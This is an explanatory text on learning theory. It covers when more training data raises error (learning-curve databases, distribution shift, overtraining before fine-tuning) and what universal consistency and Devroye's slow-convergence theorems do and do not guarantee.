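The database's first version appeared in 2022, with 20 learners and 246 datasets. *LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the large majority of curves were mostly monotone, convex and free of peaks. It measured the largest increase in error between neighbouring training-set sizes and did not test whether the increase was statistically significant. This measure can miss a slow rise. If the error goes up by 0.3 percentage points at each of ten successive sizes, it rises by 3 points in total, but the measure records only 0.3.

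The training set sizes were also more widely spaced, each about 41% larger than the one before. With 810 examples available for training, this gives 12 sizes instead of 46, so a narrow peak can fall between two of them. About 12% of the curves are missing.

When Yan and colleagues applied their own tests to the old curves, they found that 5.1% were non-monotone and 8.1% were ill-behaved. In the new database, 15.4% of the curves on the 265 datasets are ill-behaved. The original 20 learners average 14.6% on these datasets, so the newly added learners do not explain the increase.

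The two conclusions are closer than they sound, because about 85% of the new curves are still well-behaved. Mohr and colleagues also found far fewer violations when they ignored training sets with fewer than 64 or 256 examples, so many of the rises they measured occur on very small training sets.

### How much weight the percentages can bear

The tests probably raise false alarms at a rate well below 5%. A test at the 5% level can wrongly flag up to 5% of well-behaved curves, which could account for most of the 5.0% flagged for peaking and the 6.1% flagged for dipping. But the tests flag only four of the 567 curves from six tree-based learners and two recent neural networks, RealMLP and TabPFN, while a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 28. The rises are also concentrated in a few learners, which would be unlikely if they were due to chance.

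The Bonferroni correction is strict, so it probably misses some real rises. Holm's method, which is slightly less conservative, raises the share of curves classed as ill-behaved from 14.9% to 19%. But the 25 splits of a dataset share many examples, so they are less independent than a t-test assumes, which makes false alarms more likely.

"Dipping" is also a weaker claim here than in the theory, because a curve that is still raised at the last measured size might recover with more data, as it does in the motor example with the rare group at −5. A curve that ends partway down from a peak can also count as a dip, while some curves still falling at the last size might turn upwards later. The 6.1% is therefore an estimate of how often error ends above its earlier minimum on datasets of this size, and the share of permanent rises could be lower or higher.

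The default settings are another limitation. Tuning a penalty or a learning rate for each training set might lead to fewer rises in error, as theory predicts for ridge regression. Yan and colleagues left tuning for later work because the existing curves had already taken about 800,000 hours of processor time. They argue that the defaults are reasonable choices by the community, so rises under them are still relevant to practice.

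Rises in error also make it harder to plan how much data a project needs. People often estimate this by fitting a formula, such as a power law, to the first part of the learning curve, but the formulas that usually fit best can only fall or level off. Yan and colleagues found that the typical squared error of a fitted power law was more than ten times larger for non-monotone curves than for monotone ones, even at the training set sizes used for fitting. The fit tended to be worse when the rise was larger.

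### More data and different data

The database only covers adding examples from the same distribution. In practice, added data often comes from another source, and error can then rise for a different reason.

For example, suppose the owner of the inbox from the first section adds messages from a colleague's inbox, which is identical except that 20% of its two-link messages are spam instead of 80%. The designer chooses among thresholds by ERM on the error rate, so adding more of the owner's mail alone could not cause a lasting rise in error. Flagging messages with two or more links has an error rate of 25% on the owner's mail and 43% on the colleague's. Flagging only messages with four links has an error rate of 35% on the owner's mail and 17% on the colleague's. Once the colleague's messages make up more than about 28% of a large training set, flagging only four-link messages makes fewer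 mistakes on the mixture, so ERM selects that rule and the error rate on the owner's mail rises from 25% to 35%.

A richer class would not prevent this. Even if the filter could label each of the four link counts separately, so that its class contained the Bayes classifier for either inbox, it would stop flagging two-link messages once more than half of the training mail came from the colleague. The owner's error rate would then rise from 17% to 35%. The class is well specified and the objective is the error rate itself, so neither condition for dipping holds. The error rises because the filter is fitted to the mixture of both people's mail rather than to the owner's mail alone.

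Active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples people label, also changes the distribution of the training set. Loog and Viering note that researchers regularly report dips in active learning.

*EvoLM* (2025) took a language model with one billion parameters, already trained on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, and continued training it on up to 50 billion tokens from specific domains. Performance on general tasks gradually declined as the amount of domain text increased, while performance on tasks from the new domains improved up to about 32 billion tokens and levelled off by 42 billion. Mixing in a small amount of the original text reduced the decline on general tasks.

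### Language models that become harder to fine-tune

More data can also hurt when the objective changes between training and evaluation. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset, for example to follow instructions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) examines whether more pretraining always leads to a better model after fine-tuning.

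Springer and colleagues took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned each version on the same instructions, using the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each. Before fine-tuning, performance on every task they tested improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this decline catastrophic overtraining.

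The decline did not appear everywhere. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to work with images, its score on image tasks did not fall, though some of its language scores did. OLMo models with seven billion parameters also showed no such decline, up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model might need more pretraining before it shows the effect.

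The saved versions came from a single pretraining run, during which the learning rate changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the amount of data. Springer and colleagues therefore also pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then fine-tuned the models on six datasets and measured how well they predicted text. For the 30-million-parameter model, with the best learning rate for each case, long pretraining eventually worsened predictions on the fine-tuning task for two of the six datasets and predictions of ordinary web text for four.

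Springer and colleagues found that the longer a model had trained, the more a change of a given size to its parameters damaged it. Random noise had the same effect as fine-tuning. They explain this with a simple linear network that has two layers of width d and learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If someone then adds noise of variance γ² to every parameter, having learned that feature adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this is 0.5σ:

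| Strength of the new feature | Loss removed | Loss added through noise | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.06 |

Learning the first features improves the final network despite the noise. Once the remaining features are weaker than 0.5, learning each one makes the network worse, even though it would help if there were no noise. The model class contains the exact solution, so misspecification does not cause this rise in error. Springer and colleagues prove that, when fine-tuning the same kind of network, penalizing movement away from the pretrained solution delays the rise but worsens performance on the new task.

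A similar problem arises with quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that, at every model size tested, quantisation after training does more harm when the model was pretrained on more data. Beyond some amount, more data makes the quantised model worse. With the same amount of data, quantisation harms larger models less.

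It is less clear that the extra data cause the rise, because in these experiments a model that sees more tokens also trains for more steps. The linear network has no finite training set, and the rise in its error depends only on how long it trains. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the effect to the way the learning rate falls during pretraining. This leaves the model at a sharper minimum, where the loss climbs more steeply as the parameters move away.

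The decline also depends on how fine-tuning begins. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reproduces it when training switches abruptly from predicting text to following instructions. Changing gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss made the decline smaller, as did mixing a fixed share of pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data.

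## What does universal consistency guarantee?

If the model class grows with the training set, the approximation error and the estimation error can both go to zero. A learning rule is consistent for a distribution if its expected error tends to the Bayes error L*, and universally consistent if this holds for every distribution.

The guarantee covers every distribution, including some very strange ones. Devroye and colleagues give an example in which a coin toss decides how X is drawn. On heads, X is spread evenly between 0 and 1. On tails, it comes from a fixed list of all fractions in that interval, the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on. The label is 1 if X is a fraction and 0 otherwise. Fractions lie arbitrarily close to every number, so no ordinary boundary separates the two classes. Yet if a rule copies the label of the nearest training example, its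 error tends to 0 as the training set grows. The first few fractions on the list carry nearly all the probability of label 1, and a large training set contains each of them, while examples with label 0 fill the space in between.

### Weak and strong consistency

Weak consistency means that the expected error converges to L*. Because L_n is never below L*, this is equivalent to requiring that, for any fixed margin, the probability of drawing a training set whose classifier has an error more than that margin above L* tends to 0. Strong consistency means that, as a single training set keeps growing, L_n itself converges to L* with probability 1.

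A rule can be weakly consistent without being strongly consistent. Suppose we modify a strongly consistent rule so that at each sample size n, independently with probability 1/n, it ignores the data and answers 1 everywhere. Its expected error still tends to L*, because the probability of ignoring the data tends to 0. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability 1 the rule ignores the data infinitely often, and L_n does not converge. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the rule eventually stops ignoring the data and is strongly consistent again.

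### One nearest neighbour is not enough

The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training example. Let η(x) be the probability that a new input x has label 1. As n grows, the closest example gets so near x that its label is 1 with probability close to η(x). The two labels are independent, so they differ with probability close to 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), and the expected error tends to the average of this quantity over x.

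Write m for the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), which is the unavoidable error at x. The limit is then the average of 2m(1 − m). This function curves downwards, so its average is at most its value at the average m, which is L*. Hence

L* ≤ limiting error ≤ 2L*(1 − L*).

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published this bound in 1967, under continuity conditions that later proofs removed. If the more common label has probability 0.9 at every input, the Bayes error is 10% and the nearest-neighbour rule's error rate tends to 18%, which equals the upper bound. In the inbox example from the first section, where L* is 17%, the rule's error rate tends to 27.0%, and the bound is 28.2%. Even with unlimited training mail, the rule does worse than the best threshold, which has an error rate of 25%.

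A vote among the k nearest neighbours does better. For a fixed odd k, the limiting error at x is

m + (1 − 2m) × P(more than half of k labels are wrong),

where each label is wrong with probability m. For the inbox this gives:

| Neighbours, k | Limiting error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% |
| 3 | 21.7% |
| 5 | 19.7% |
| 11 | 17.8% |
| 101 | 17.0% |

Devroye and colleagues prove that the limit is at most L* + 1/√(ek) for every distribution, where e is about 2.718. But for any fixed k, the limit equals L* only if η(x) is 0, 1/2 or 1 at essentially every input. For the limit to equal L* in general, k has to grow without bound.

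But k must not grow too fast. If k equals n, the rule gives every input the most common label in the training set, and its error on the inbox tends to 43%.

### Stone's theorem

In 1977, Charles Stone proved that the k-nearest-neighbour rule is universally consistent if k tends to infinity and k/n tends to 0 as the number of training examples, n, grows. This was the first proof of universal consistency for any rule. Taking k = √n meets both conditions. The rule then uses 100 neighbours when there are 10,000 examples, and 1,000 when there are a million.

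His theorem covers any rule that takes a weighted vote among the training labels, with weights that depend on the inputs, are never negative and sum to 1. Such a rule is universally consistent if, for every distribution of X,

1. the expected total weight of examples farther from X than any fixed distance tends to 0;
2. the expected value of the largest single weight tends to 0;
3. there is a constant c such that, for every non-negative function f with a finite average, the expected weighted average of f over the training inputs is at most c times the average of f(X).

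In the k-nearest-neighbour rule, each neighbour has weight 1/k, so the second condition requires k to grow. The first condition holds if k/n tends to 0, because a ball around x with probability p contains about pn training examples. That number eventually exceeds k, so all the neighbours lie inside the ball.

The third condition prevents a few training examples from influencing the predictions at too many inputs. Stone verified it by covering the space with cones that start at a point x and extend 30 degrees to either side of their axes. If two points lie in the same cone, the one farther from x is closer to the other point than to x. So x can be among the k nearest neighbours of only the k closest points in each cone. Six cones cover the plane, so there x can be a neighbour of at most 6k points. The number of cones needed is finite in any finite dimension, but it grows exponentially with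 the dimension.

### A proof for the histogram rule

The histogram rule divides the input space into cubes with sides of length h and gives each cube the most common label among its training examples. With n training examples and d features, the rule is universally consistent if h tends to 0 and nh^d tends to infinity as n grows. Devroye and colleagues prove this in a few steps.

**From labels to probabilities.** Let η̂(x) be the share of label 1 among the training examples in the cell containing x. The rule answers 1 when η̂(x) exceeds one half. It can disagree with the Bayes classifier only where η̂(x) and η(x) are on different sides of one half, and there the distance between them is at least |η(x) − ½|. Each disagreement adds 2|η(x) − ½| to the error at x, so

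L_n − L* ≤ 2 E|η̂(X) − η(X)|.

It is therefore enough to show that the right-hand side tends to 0. Let η̄(x) be the true average of η over the cell. Then

|η̂ − η| ≤ |η̄ − η| + |η̂ − η̄|.

**Shrinking cells remove the approximation error.** The term |η̄ − η| is the error from treating all points in a cell alike. If η is continuous, it varies little within a small cell, so the term tends to 0 as h does. If η is not continuous, a continuous function can be chosen arbitrarily close to it on average, and the same argument applies to that function.

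**The estimation error vanishes as cells fill.** The term |η̂ − η̄| is the error of a sample average. If the cell contains N training examples, the expected error is at most 1/(2√N), so it tends to 0 if the number of examples in a random input's cell grows without bound.

**Why the cells fill.** A large enough ball contains nearly all the probability and touches at most on the order of 1/h^d cells. For any fixed number M, a cell is sparse if its probability is at most 2M/n. The sparse cells in the ball have a total probability of at most order M/(nh^d), which tends to 0. Every other cell has an expected count of more than 2M examples, so by Chebyshev's inequality a random input is unlikely to land in one that received M or fewer. Inputs outside the ball can be made as rare as we like by enlarging it, so N exceeds any fixed M with a probability that tends to 1.

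For one feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, h could be n^(−1/3):

| Training examples | Width of a cell | Examples per cell | 1/(2√N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.0005 |

If h stayed at 0.1, the model class would be fixed, so its approximation error would remain. If h were 1/n, the average cell would hold one example however large n became, so the votes would never become reliable.

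The proof's condition is stronger than classification requires, because η̂ only has to be on the correct side of one half. Devroye and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that weights training examples by a bell curve of fixed width. Suppose all inputs lie at two equally common points, one standard deviation of the curve apart, and the label is always 1 at one point and 0 at the other. The estimates then tend to 0.62 and 0.38 instead of 1 and 0, but the error rate still tends to 0.

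The cells need not form a regular grid either. *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* (2019) gives conditions under which a histogram-type rule with random partitions is consistent. The cell size s and log n/(ns^d) must both tend to 0, and the number of cells may grow no faster than a power of n.

### Other consistent methods and their tuning

Structural risk minimisation extends ERM to a sequence of model classes, such as polynomial boundaries of increasing degree. Each class has a finite VC dimension, and together the classes must contain classifiers with error rates arbitrarily close to L* for every distribution. The method adds a penalty to each classifier's training error and picks the classifier with the lowest total. The penalty increases with the VC dimension of the classifier's class and, for any fixed class, tends to 0 as n grows.

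The VC bound shows why this works. Suppose the penalties are large enough that, with probability tending to 1, they cover the gap between training error and true error in all classes at once. Then the selected classifier's error rate is at most its training error plus its penalty, and this total is no higher than the total for the best classifier in any class j. That classifier's total is at most the best error rate in class j plus twice the penalty for j. The penalty vanishes as n grows, so the limit of the selected classifier's error rate is no higher than the best error rate in class j. Since this holds for every j, the limit is L*.

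A kernel support vector machine minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty, λ times the squared norm of its scoring function, where the norm measures the function's complexity. Suppose the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region and the kernel, like the Gaussian kernel, can approximate every continuous function there. Letting λ tend to 0 then removes the approximation error, but λ has to fall more slowly than 1/n, as λ = 1/√n does, to keep the training loss close to the true loss. The zero function has a hinge loss of 1 and no penalty, so the selected function's norm is at most 1/√λ. Over all functions within that bound, the gap between training loss and true loss is of order 1/√(λn), which tends to 0 if λn tends to infinity. Because the hinge loss is classification-calibrated, the error rate then tends to L*.

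*Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ko and Huo, 2024) describes a theorem that András Faragó and Gábor Lugosi published in 1993 for neural networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped units. If the number of units grows without bound but more slowly than n/log n, where n is the number of training examples, a suitable choice of network is universally consistent. A width of √n satisfies this condition. With a million examples, √n is 1,000 units, while n/log n is about 72,000. Ko and Huo point out that finding the suitable network is computationally infeasible, so the theorem does not cover networks trained in the usual way.

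### Which spaces allow it?

Some inputs, such as texts or curves, are not naturally lists of d numbers, but we can still measure the distance between any two of them. A set with such a distance is called a metric space. *Universal Bayes Consistency in Metric Spaces* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2019) determines exactly which metric spaces allow universal consistency.

Their rule, OptiNet, works much like a histogram whose cells adapt to the data:

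1. For a given distance γ, it selects training inputs that are at least γ apart, until it can add no more.
2. It assigns every training example to the nearest selected input and gives each selected input the most common label in its group.
3. It classifies a new input by the label of the nearest selected input.
4. It repeats this for every distance that occurs between two training inputs, and keeps the γ with the lowest upper bound on the error rate.

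A small γ removes the approximation error. The estimation error vanishes because, for any fixed γ, the number of selected inputs grows more slowly than n, so the average group keeps getting larger. The whole procedure takes time of order n².

Hanneke and colleagues prove that OptiNet is strongly universally consistent on every essentially separable space. A space is separable if it has a countable subset with points arbitrarily close to every point in the space. It is essentially separable if every probability distribution on it assigns probability 1 to some separable part. The space of finite-length texts is essentially separable under any distance, because there are only countably many such texts. On a space that is not essentially separable, no rule is universally consistent.

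This exception has little practical importance, since the spaces used in statistics are all essentially separable. Mathematicians widely believe that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute that any other kind exists. The choice of rule matters more, because the k-nearest-neighbour rule can fail in infinite-dimensional spaces, where Stone's argument with a finite number of cones does not apply, while OptiNet succeeds wherever any rule can. Support vector machines can also be universally consistent on compact metric spaces, given a suitable kernel.

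### Rules that fit their training data exactly

All these methods average out noisy labels, so most of them misclassify some of their own training examples. Large neural networks often fit every training label, including the wrong ones, but this does not by itself prevent consistency.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) constructs a simple rule that shows why. In the inbox example, every message would carry its number of links and a random 40-bit identifier. The rule stores all training messages. If a new message matches a stored one exactly, the rule returns the stored label. Otherwise it takes a majority vote among the training messages with the same number of links. With 1,000 messages, the chance that any two coincide is below one in a million, so the rule almost certainly fits its training set perfectly. But the chance that a new message matches a stored one is only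 about one in a billion, so the memorised labels do practically no harm. If the identifiers lengthen fast enough as n grows, the error tends to 17%, the Bayes error.

The wrong labels are harmless here because each affects almost no new inputs, but they do lasting harm if the rule extends them to nearby inputs. Suppose there is one feature and the more common label has probability 0.9 everywhere. The rule fits every training label, and when two neighbouring examples have the same label, it predicts that label everywhere between them. Two neighbouring examples both have the rarer label 1% of the time. Between them, the rule is wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%, so its error is at least 10.8% at any sample size. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (2021) uses this idea to prove that such rules stay above the Bayes error on noisy data with one feature, and stresses that the result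 may not carry over to higher dimensions.

A related result does hold in any fixed dimension. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) studies functions that fit noisy data exactly and are nearly as smooth as any exact fit can be. For a range of smoothness measures, the expected loss of these functions stays at least a constant above the lowest possible loss. The number of noisy examples grows in proportion to n, and each spoils the fit in a region whose volume shrinks like 1/n, so the total volume of these regions does not shrink. The theorem mainly concerns regression losses, and a function with a poor squared loss can still be on the right side of one half, the threshold for classification. The paper also cites work in which kernel methods that fit the data exactly are consistent if the kernel width is well chosen.

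Results for neural networks are mixed. One study considered two-layer networks and data whose true label is always the same, with some labels flipped at random. The flipped labels became harmless when the number of features was at least of order n² log n, where n is the number of training examples, but not when there was only one feature. The first result requires the number of features to grow faster than the number of examples, so it does not show consistency for a fixed distribution.

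Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, obtain consistency with a fixed number of features, for networks of infinite width and depth. In this limit, the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, determines what kind of classifier the network becomes:

| Activation function | Limiting classifier | Consistent? |
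|---|---|---|
| max(x, 0), known as ReLU | The most common training label everywhere | No |
| (x² − 1)/√2 | One nearest neighbour | No |
| (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12, for d = 2 | A vote with weights close to 1/distance² at short distances | Yes |

In the last case, the weight of a training example becomes infinite as the new input approaches it, so the rule fits every training label. For other dimensions, the activation function must make the weights behave like 1/distance^d. With a higher power, the closest examples dominate as in the nearest-neighbour rule, and with a lower power, distant examples have too much influence.

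The theorem requires inputs with a density on part of a sphere, so it does not cover every distribution. It also has little bearing on ordinary ReLU networks, because a finite network does not simply return the most common label.

### What the definition leaves out

Universal consistency guarantees only the limit of the error as the sample grows. The error need not fall with every added example, and the guarantee gives no sample size at which the error is within a given distance of L*.

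If the labels alternate between 0 and 1 in stripes of width 0.001, the Bayes error is 0. Under the histogram rule with cell width h = n^(−1/3), a million examples give cells 0.01 wide. Each cell covers five stripes of each label, so the error is 50%, the same as guessing. With a billion examples, the cells are as narrow as the stripes, and the error is practically 0. Stripes a tenth as wide require a trillion examples. Since the stripes can be arbitrarily narrow, no sample size guarantees that this rule's error is near the Bayes error on every distribution. Devroye proved in 1982 that the same is true of every other rule.

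## What did Devroye prove about slow convergence?

Narrow stripes defeat the histogram rule, but someone who expected stripes could design a rule that finds them quickly. Luc Devroye's results cover every possible rule. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved the first two below, and Devroye and colleagues later strengthened the second into the third. For any learning rule, there is a distribution with these properties:

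| Result | Bayes error L* | Expected error exceeds L* by at least | At which sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1982) | 0 | a number as close to 1/2 as we like | One n, chosen in advance |
| Second (1982) | Any chosen value between 0 and 1/2 | a_n, for any chosen sequence that tends to 0 | Infinitely many n |
| Third (1996) | 0 | a_n, for any decreasing sequence that tends to 0 and starts at 1/16 or below | Every n |

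The distribution may change with n in the first result, but must be the same for every n in the other two. The third result needs some upper limit on the sequence, because a rule that ignores the data and tosses a coin has an error of exactly 1/2 on every distribution. The value 1/16 comes from the method of proof.

### A bad distribution for each sample size

To prove the first result, let X take K values, each with probability 1/K, and toss a fair coin once for each value to fix its label. X then determines the label, so L* = 0 however the coins land.

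Now train any rule on n examples and give it a new input. The new input differs from all n training inputs with probability (1 − 1/K)^n. When it does, the training set contains no information about its coin, so the rule's answer is wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over all the ways the coins can land, the expected error is therefore at least

½ (1 − 1/K)^n.

With K = 1,000 and n = 100, this is 45.2%.

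The bound is for an average over labellings, but the theorem requires one particular labelling. An average can't exceed its largest value, so at least one labelling gives the rule an expected error of 45.2% or more. The table illustrates this with the smallest case, which has two inputs and one training example. It compares a rule that gives both inputs the label from the training example with a rule that predicts 0 for the input not in the training example.

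| Labels of the two inputs | Copy the seen label | Answer 0 if unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 and 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 and 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 and 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 25% | 25% |

Both rules average 25%, as the formula gives for K = 2 and n = 1. Each has an error of 50% on some labelling, but not the same one. A designer can choose which labellings a rule does well on, but can't lower the average.

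Increasing K brings the bound as close to 1/2 as we like. Taking K = n/(2ε) is enough to make the expected error at least 1/2 − ε. With a hundred million training examples and ε = 0.01, K is five billion inputs, fewer than the number of ways to answer 33 yes-or-no questions. So no rule trained on a hundred million examples can guarantee an error below 49% on every distribution, even when the labels contain no noise.

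This rules out a uniform rate, meaning a speed of convergence that holds with the same constants for all distributions, but convergence can still be fast on each distribution separately. If K stays at 1,000 while n grows, a rule that memorises the labels has an expected error of 18.4% at n = 1,000 and 0.3% at n = 5,000, and the error keeps falling exponentially. The error stays high only if we keep increasing K. The first result therefore leaves open whether some rule has a universal rate, which holds for every distribution but with constants that may depend on the distribution.

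### A rule that memorises labels

With infinitely many inputs, we no longer need to change the distribution as n grows. Suppose that a mail filter sees only the sender of each message, and that every sender sends either only spam or only wanted mail. Number the senders 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most frequent to the least, and let

P(X > i) = 1/log₂(i + 2).

Sender 1 then accounts for 36.9% of the mail, sender 2 for 13.1% and sender 3 for 6.9%. Sender 1,000 sends only about one message in 69,000, but the senders after it together send 10% of the mail.

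The filter memorises the label of every sender in its training set and tosses a coin for any other. It never makes a mistake on a sender it has seen, so its expected error is half the probability that a new message comes from an unseen sender. If p_i is the share of mail from sender i, this equals

½ Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

The last column of the table gives half of P(X > n). The error can't be lower than this, because n messages come from at most n different senders. Even if those are the n most frequent senders, a new message comes from someone else with probability P(X > n).

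| Training messages, n | Expected error | Half of P(X > n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.0% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| 10⁸ | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Each n in the table is the square of the one above it, and each squaring roughly halves the error. The values in the last column halve almost exactly, because the logarithm of n² is twice the logarithm of n. The error itself falls slightly faster, so reducing it from 6.0% to 3.0% takes about 12 million messages instead of a hundred million. Reducing it to 0.1% would take more than 10¹⁵⁵ messages.

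These numbers are the same whichever senders are spammers. No other rule has a lower error when averaged over all labellings, because the training set contains no information about the unseen senders. Another rule can do much better on a particular labelling. For example, if the spammers were exactly the even-numbered senders, a filter that checked for this pattern would soon make no mistakes.

Memorising also works only when inputs recur. When X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error stays at 50%, as in the first section, so this rule is not universally consistent. But the theorem applies equally to universally consistent rules.

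### One distribution for every sample size

The averaging argument from the first proof works here too, but only for one n at a time. The bad labelling it gives for n = 100 may differ from the one it gives for n = 10,000.

A slowly falling average over many distributions is not enough to prove that the error falls slowly on one of them. Antos and Lugosi (1998) give an example in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*. In a version with senders, exactly one sender z is a spammer, and the filter flags only senders whose spam it has already seen. If sender z has probability p_z, the filter's error is p_z(1 − p_z)^n, which falls exponentially for every z. Now let sender i have probability 1/(i(i + 1)), and average the error over z, weighting each z by its probability. The average is about 0.44/n^(3/2), which falls far more slowly than the error for any single z. This happens because most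 of the average comes from senders whose probability is around 1/n, and these senders change as n grows.

Devroye and colleagues avoid this problem by showing that with random labels the error is almost never much lower than its average. Let a_n be any decreasing sequence that tends to 0, with a₁ at most 1/16, and let T_n = P(X > n).

1. Number the inputs in order of decreasing probability, and choose the probabilities so that T_n is at least 8a_n and also at least 32n p_(n+1) for every n.
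2. Toss a fair coin to fix the label of each input. Again L* = 0.
3. After n examples, the unseen inputs have a total probability of at least T_n. The rule's answers on them are independent of their coins, so on average it gets half of this probability wrong. The average error is at least T_n/2, which is at least 4a_n.
4. An error below 2a_n would be less than half of T_n/2. Because of the second condition in step 1, each unseen input carries only a small part of T_n, and so many independent coins contribute that their total stays close to its average. Falling below T_n/4 would take a deviation of at least 2.8√n standard deviations. Devroye and colleagues bound the probability of this by e^(−2n).
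5. The sum of e^(−2n) over all n from 1 upwards is 0.157. With probability of at least 84%, the error is therefore at least 2a_n at every n.
6. The 84% is an average over labellings, so some labelling reaches at least 84% by itself. With that labelling fixed, the expected error is at least 0.84 × 2a_n for every n, which is more than a_n.

Step 5 shows that a single labelling works for all sample sizes. The chance of an exception at sample size n falls so fast as n grows that the chance of any exception, across all sample sizes, stays below 16%.

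Step 1 divides the inputs into consecutive blocks with total probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and makes the probability of input i within each block proportional to 1/i. If n falls in a given block, all the later blocks lie beyond n, and their total probability equals that block's. The first condition holds if every block is long enough that 8a_n has fallen to the next block's probability by the time the next block starts. The second holds if the sum of 1/i over each block is at least 32. These sums must also grow from block to block to keep the probabilities in decreasing order. The first block alone needs about 44 trillion inputs to reach a sum of 32. The more slowly a_n falls, the longer the blocks have to be.

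The proof also shows that the bad labellings are common. Because the probability in step 5 is at least 84%, at least 68% of random labellings keep the expected error above a_n at every n. But a random labelling has no pattern, and the proof doesn't show whether real problems are like this.

### The distribution depends on the rule

The distribution in the theorem depends on the rule. No single distribution from the proof makes every rule converge slowly, because a rule with that distribution's correct labelling built in makes no mistakes at any sample size.

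Such a rule can even be universally consistent. It can use the built-in labels until one of them disagrees with a training example, then switch permanently to the histogram rule. If the built-in labels are wrong on a set of inputs with positive probability, a disagreement eventually occurs. Devroye and colleagues set a related exercise under the heading that there is no super-classifier. Given any rule, the reader has to find a universally consistent rule and a distribution on which it has a lower expected error at every n. The construction above solves the exercise. The new rule still converges slowly on some distributions with other labels.

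A single distribution can nevertheless slow down every rule that runs on a computer. By the proof above, random labels keep any given rule's expected error above a_n from some sample size onwards, with probability 1. There are only countably many computer programs, and countably many events of probability 1 all occur together with probability 1. So one labelling eventually keeps every program's expected error above a_n, although the sample size at which this starts may differ between programs. A rule with this labelling built in would avoid the slowdown, but it is not a program, because no finite text can describe the labelling.

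The third result also rules out a universal rate of convergence. Suppose a rule's error were at most L* + c/log log log n on every distribution for large n, with c allowed to depend on the distribution. By the theorem, the error on some distribution stays above a constant times 1/√(log log log n). This is larger than c/log log log n for all large n, whatever c is, so no such rule exists. The same argument works for any other rate. Even 1/log log log n shrinks extremely slowly. It is still 0.59 at n = 10¹⁰⁰, and n must have about three trillion digits before it falls to half that.

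### Extra conditions that do not help

The proofs use a list of separate inputs, but they also work for a continuous input. Suppose X is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the interval is divided into pieces whose lengths are the probabilities p_i, and all points in a piece share the same random label. An example then reveals the label of the piece it lands in and nothing about the others, so the same argument applies. Convergence can therefore be arbitrarily slow even when the exact distribution of X is known.

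Devroye and colleagues list further conditions under which both theorems still hold. In one, X is uniform and η(x), the probability of label 1 at x, has derivatives of every order. Such an η can still be arbitrarily steep, so it can rise and fall within arbitrarily narrow regions. In another, the points with label 1 form a closed, bounded convex region of the plane that contains the origin. Even with the restriction to convex regions, for any finite set of points on a circle, a region can contain any chosen subset and leave out the rest.

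Convergence can also be arbitrarily slow when the labels are noisy. For example, a distribution has a Bayes error of 20% if 40% of its examples fall on one extra input, whose label is a fair coin toss each time, and the other 60% come from a distribution like the one in the proof. Every rule is wrong half the time on the extra input, which adds 20 percentage points to its error. Its excess over the Bayes error is therefore 0.6 times its error on the other examples.

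There is also no guaranteed rate for estimating the probabilities of infinitely many outcomes from a sample, when the error is measured by the sum of the absolute errors. If some method had one, we could use it to estimate how often each input occurs with label 0 and how often with label 1, and then predict the label with the larger estimate. The excess error of this classifier would be at most half the sum of the two estimation errors, so it would also have a guaranteed rate, which is impossible. Estimating a probability density has no guaranteed rate either, as Lucien Birgé first proved in 1986 by a different argument.

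### Cover's earlier result

Thomas Cover had taken up the question in a 1968 conference paper. His positive result is about one nearest neighbour with a single feature. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014) report in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* that if the density of each class has a bounded third derivative, the expected error converges at order 1/n². Doubling the sample then divides the remaining distance to the limit by about four. This limit is the nearest-neighbour rule's own limiting error, which is usually above L*.

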